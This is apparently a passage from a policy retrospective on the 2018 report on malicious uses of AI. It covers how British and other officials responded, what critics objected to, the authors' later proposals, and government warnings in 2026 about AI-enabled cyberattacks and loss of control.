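The UK government's *AI in the UK*, published on 28 June 2018, reported that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, agreed with the Lords' recommendation on grants. The funder said that its existing peer review already assessed ethical issues and would take concerns about AI into account. The government did not offer the new condition the Lords had wanted, which would have required applicants to include a statement on misuse. Existing reviews can catch misuse if reviewers think to look for it, but a required statement would have made applicants think about it too.

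The committee was also surprised that an interim government strategy on cybersecurity science discussed the benefits of AI but not the risks. It asked for the final strategy to cover both, and for research on protecting data sets from sabotage. The government welcomed the first request and said the department responsible for digital policy would consider it, but its answer did not mention the research.

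The committee thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and the government agreed. The committee also called for a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. Britain held one at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and misuse was one of its main subjects.

In the Lords debate of 19 November, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the committee, called the government's response "a mixed scorecard" (Hansard, 2018). He discussed public trust, data, skills, health and weapons, but did not mention the misuse condition for grants or the cybersecurity strategy. Ministers had little reason to revisit these measures if the committee's own chairman didn't press for them.

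Clement-Jones also complained of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" in the media. He was describing the background to the whole inquiry, not judging the 2018 report, which came out after most of the inquiry had taken place.

### Responses outside Britain

Jack Clark, a co-author who then worked at OpenAI, testified to a US House subcommittee on information technology in April 2018. That September the subcommittee named malicious use as one of four main problems raised by AI, along with job losses, privacy and bias. In February 2019 the European Parliament included a section on malicious use in a resolution on AI and robotics. Others were raising the subject too, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed to legislators' interest.

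The link is clearer at the United Nations, whose crime research institute and counter-terrorism office published *Algorithms and Terrorism* in 2021. It cites the 2018 report and similarly groups threats as cyber, physical and political. It found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were using AI directly. A year earlier, the institute worked with the security company Trend Micro and the EU's police agency, Europol, on *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. They examined criminals' discussions on underground forums, which provided better evidence of criminals' interest in AI than the 2018 report's scenarios.

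### Was the report too speculative?

Ilia Kolochenko, the security company executive who told Gizmodo that the report exaggerated, called machine learning an "auxiliary accelerator" for criminals. He expected no substantial new risks from AI "in the digital space" for at least five years.

The forecast ran to February 2023 and holds up fairly well. Fraudsters had used cloned voices by then, but investigators did not publicly describe AI agents carrying out most of a break-in until late 2025. According to Gizmodo, Kolochenko also predicted that business would continue as usual for a decade, but that forecast has failed.

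Kolochenko also argued that people should distinguish today's software from "strong AI" that could replace the human brain. This is true, but it doesn't count against the report, which mostly left human-level AI out of its scope. The report's argument about costs applies even to quite limited systems, as long as they are cheap and criminals can run many copies. The Gizmodo article includes no reply to Kolochenko from the authors, though the journalist called the idea that no substantial risks would emerge "a bit pie-in-the-sky".

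Gizmodo also made nearly the opposite complaint, that some of the report covered dangers readers already knew about, since Russia had apparently misused social media during the 2016 American election. Each complaint is fair about a different part of the report. The authors had acknowledged that propaganda and surveillance were already familiar problems and that the cleaning-robot assassin was speculative, which it remains.

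Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, took the warnings seriously but told the World Economic Forum that the danger was not new. He said that turning every traffic light in a city green at once would cause disaster even without self-driving cars. This is a good objection to treating centralised control as a special problem of AI. It is a weaker objection to the report's point about fraud, where AI matters because it removes the cost of human labour.

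The 2018 scenarios had no dates or probabilities, so critics who called them far-fetched and supporters who called them early had no way to settle the disagreement. More recent forecasts are meant to be easier to check. The Belfer Center paper on AI-enabled terrorism, for example, makes nine predictions that events could prove false.

### Open research and ordinary power

Another objection is that alarm about misuse damages open research. Anima Anandkumar and others argued this forcefully when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In the report, Brundage and colleagues stressed the benefits of openness and said they wanted a discussion rather than a particular solution. But DW's coverage left out these qualifications, so anyone who knew the report only through DW might reasonably have feared a campaign for secrecy.

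A focus on criminals, terrorists and rogue states can also distract from harm done by companies and ordinary governments, including elected ones. Wendell Wallach told the World Economic Forum that political leaders would use the new tools to track and manipulate people in their own countries.

In the November 2018 debate, Lord Hollick raised the deal that gave Google's AI company DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records from a London hospital. The Information Commissioner had ruled that the deal failed to comply with data protection law. The deal wouldn't count as malicious use under the 2018 definition because nobody had set out to hurt the patients.

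The report's call for a wider public debate partly answers this. The authors also had good reason to limit their subject, since researchers had already paid more attention to unintended harms such as biased algorithms. But the report lists police use of face recognition and social network analysis among the possible defences. A government could use the same tools to monitor its critics, and the authors give little guidance on how to prevent that beyond calling for safeguards and public discussion.

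Duncan Tait, a regional chief executive of the technology company Fujitsu, responded to the report by asking for a "measured approach" and more attention to retraining and job security. The report had deliberately left out unemployment, and retraining workers would not prevent fraud.

### What the authors wrote later

Some of the authors later developed or revised their advice. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin, Belfield and many others wrote that existing regulations and norms were not enough to ensure responsible AI development. They proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and a way for companies to share information about incidents. These proposals clearly improved on the 2018 recommendations, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor much more easily than whether it has a culture of responsibility.

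Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the 2018 report, questioned its advice to borrow practices from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can repair it, but that this may not be true of AI research. A bank can stop using voices to identify customers soon after someone publishes a voice-cloning method, but it is much harder to stop people from trusting a relative's voice on the telephone. This limits the 2018 recommendation, though the report did say to borrow practices only "where applicable".

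Neither of these papers checks the 2018 forecasts one by one. In an essay looking back at the report, Belfield keeps to its basic premise that AI, like any other powerful technology, can help or harm people.

### Official warnings in 2026

British ministers and intelligence officials now talk about AI misuse in much the same terms as the press did in 2018. But their statements concern models and attacks that did not exist when the report came out, so they are not responses to it.

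On 21 April 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about criminals' growing use of AI in cyberattacks. In his written answer, the Home Office's *Cybercrime* (2026), he said that new models were becoming more capable at a speed and scale "not thought possible a year ago". Ministers had written to businesses about the threat on 15 April.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries followed with a rare joint statement on 22 June, shortly after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Grice (2026) reports in *'Act now': AI models capable of attacks on governments months away* that the agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They named no company or model. They told organisations to treat the danger as a business risk for their leaders, rather than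 a purely technical problem.

The agencies have been largely right about capability so far. A little over five months later, AISI reported that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network, though the network had no active defenders. That test can't show whether attacks on real governments have become equally easy.

Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, argued on 6 July that countries should agree on international rules for AI before a disaster. In an essay for the think tank Chatham House, she wrote that nuclear agreements came only after the world had seen the bomb's power (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). She wants the United States and China to take part.

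The case for acting early is even stronger than she suggests, since the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The nuclear analogy is weaker for most misuse of AI. Brundage and colleagues expected a constant stream of small and medium-sized attacks, and fraud or ransomware may do enormous damage without a single event that shocks governments into an agreement.

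Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, gave the broadest of these warnings at the Doha Forum on 5 December. According to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*, she said MI6 was watching for rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, attack critical infrastructure, or break the encryption that protects the world economy. She also warned that AI could become too capable for people to control. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control was a major topic of the 2018 report.

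Metreweli asked developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep people involved in important decisions. She said regulation would lag behind the technology, so developers should not "wait to be compelled". Her request, like the 2018 report's culture of responsibility, depends on companies' goodwill. It is also slightly at odds with Cooper's call for rules, although Metreweli said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement.

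The same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week after the attack. "AI-enabled" could mean that AI planned the break-in or only that it wrote an email, so the case is still weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

CIA director John Ratcliffe was more relaxed in his response to Metreweli's speech. He emphasised what AI could do for disease research and for food and water supplies, and said that, as with any technology, people should make sure it was "properly directed". He was asking for less than Metreweli, who had said that no country could make AI safe alone, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".
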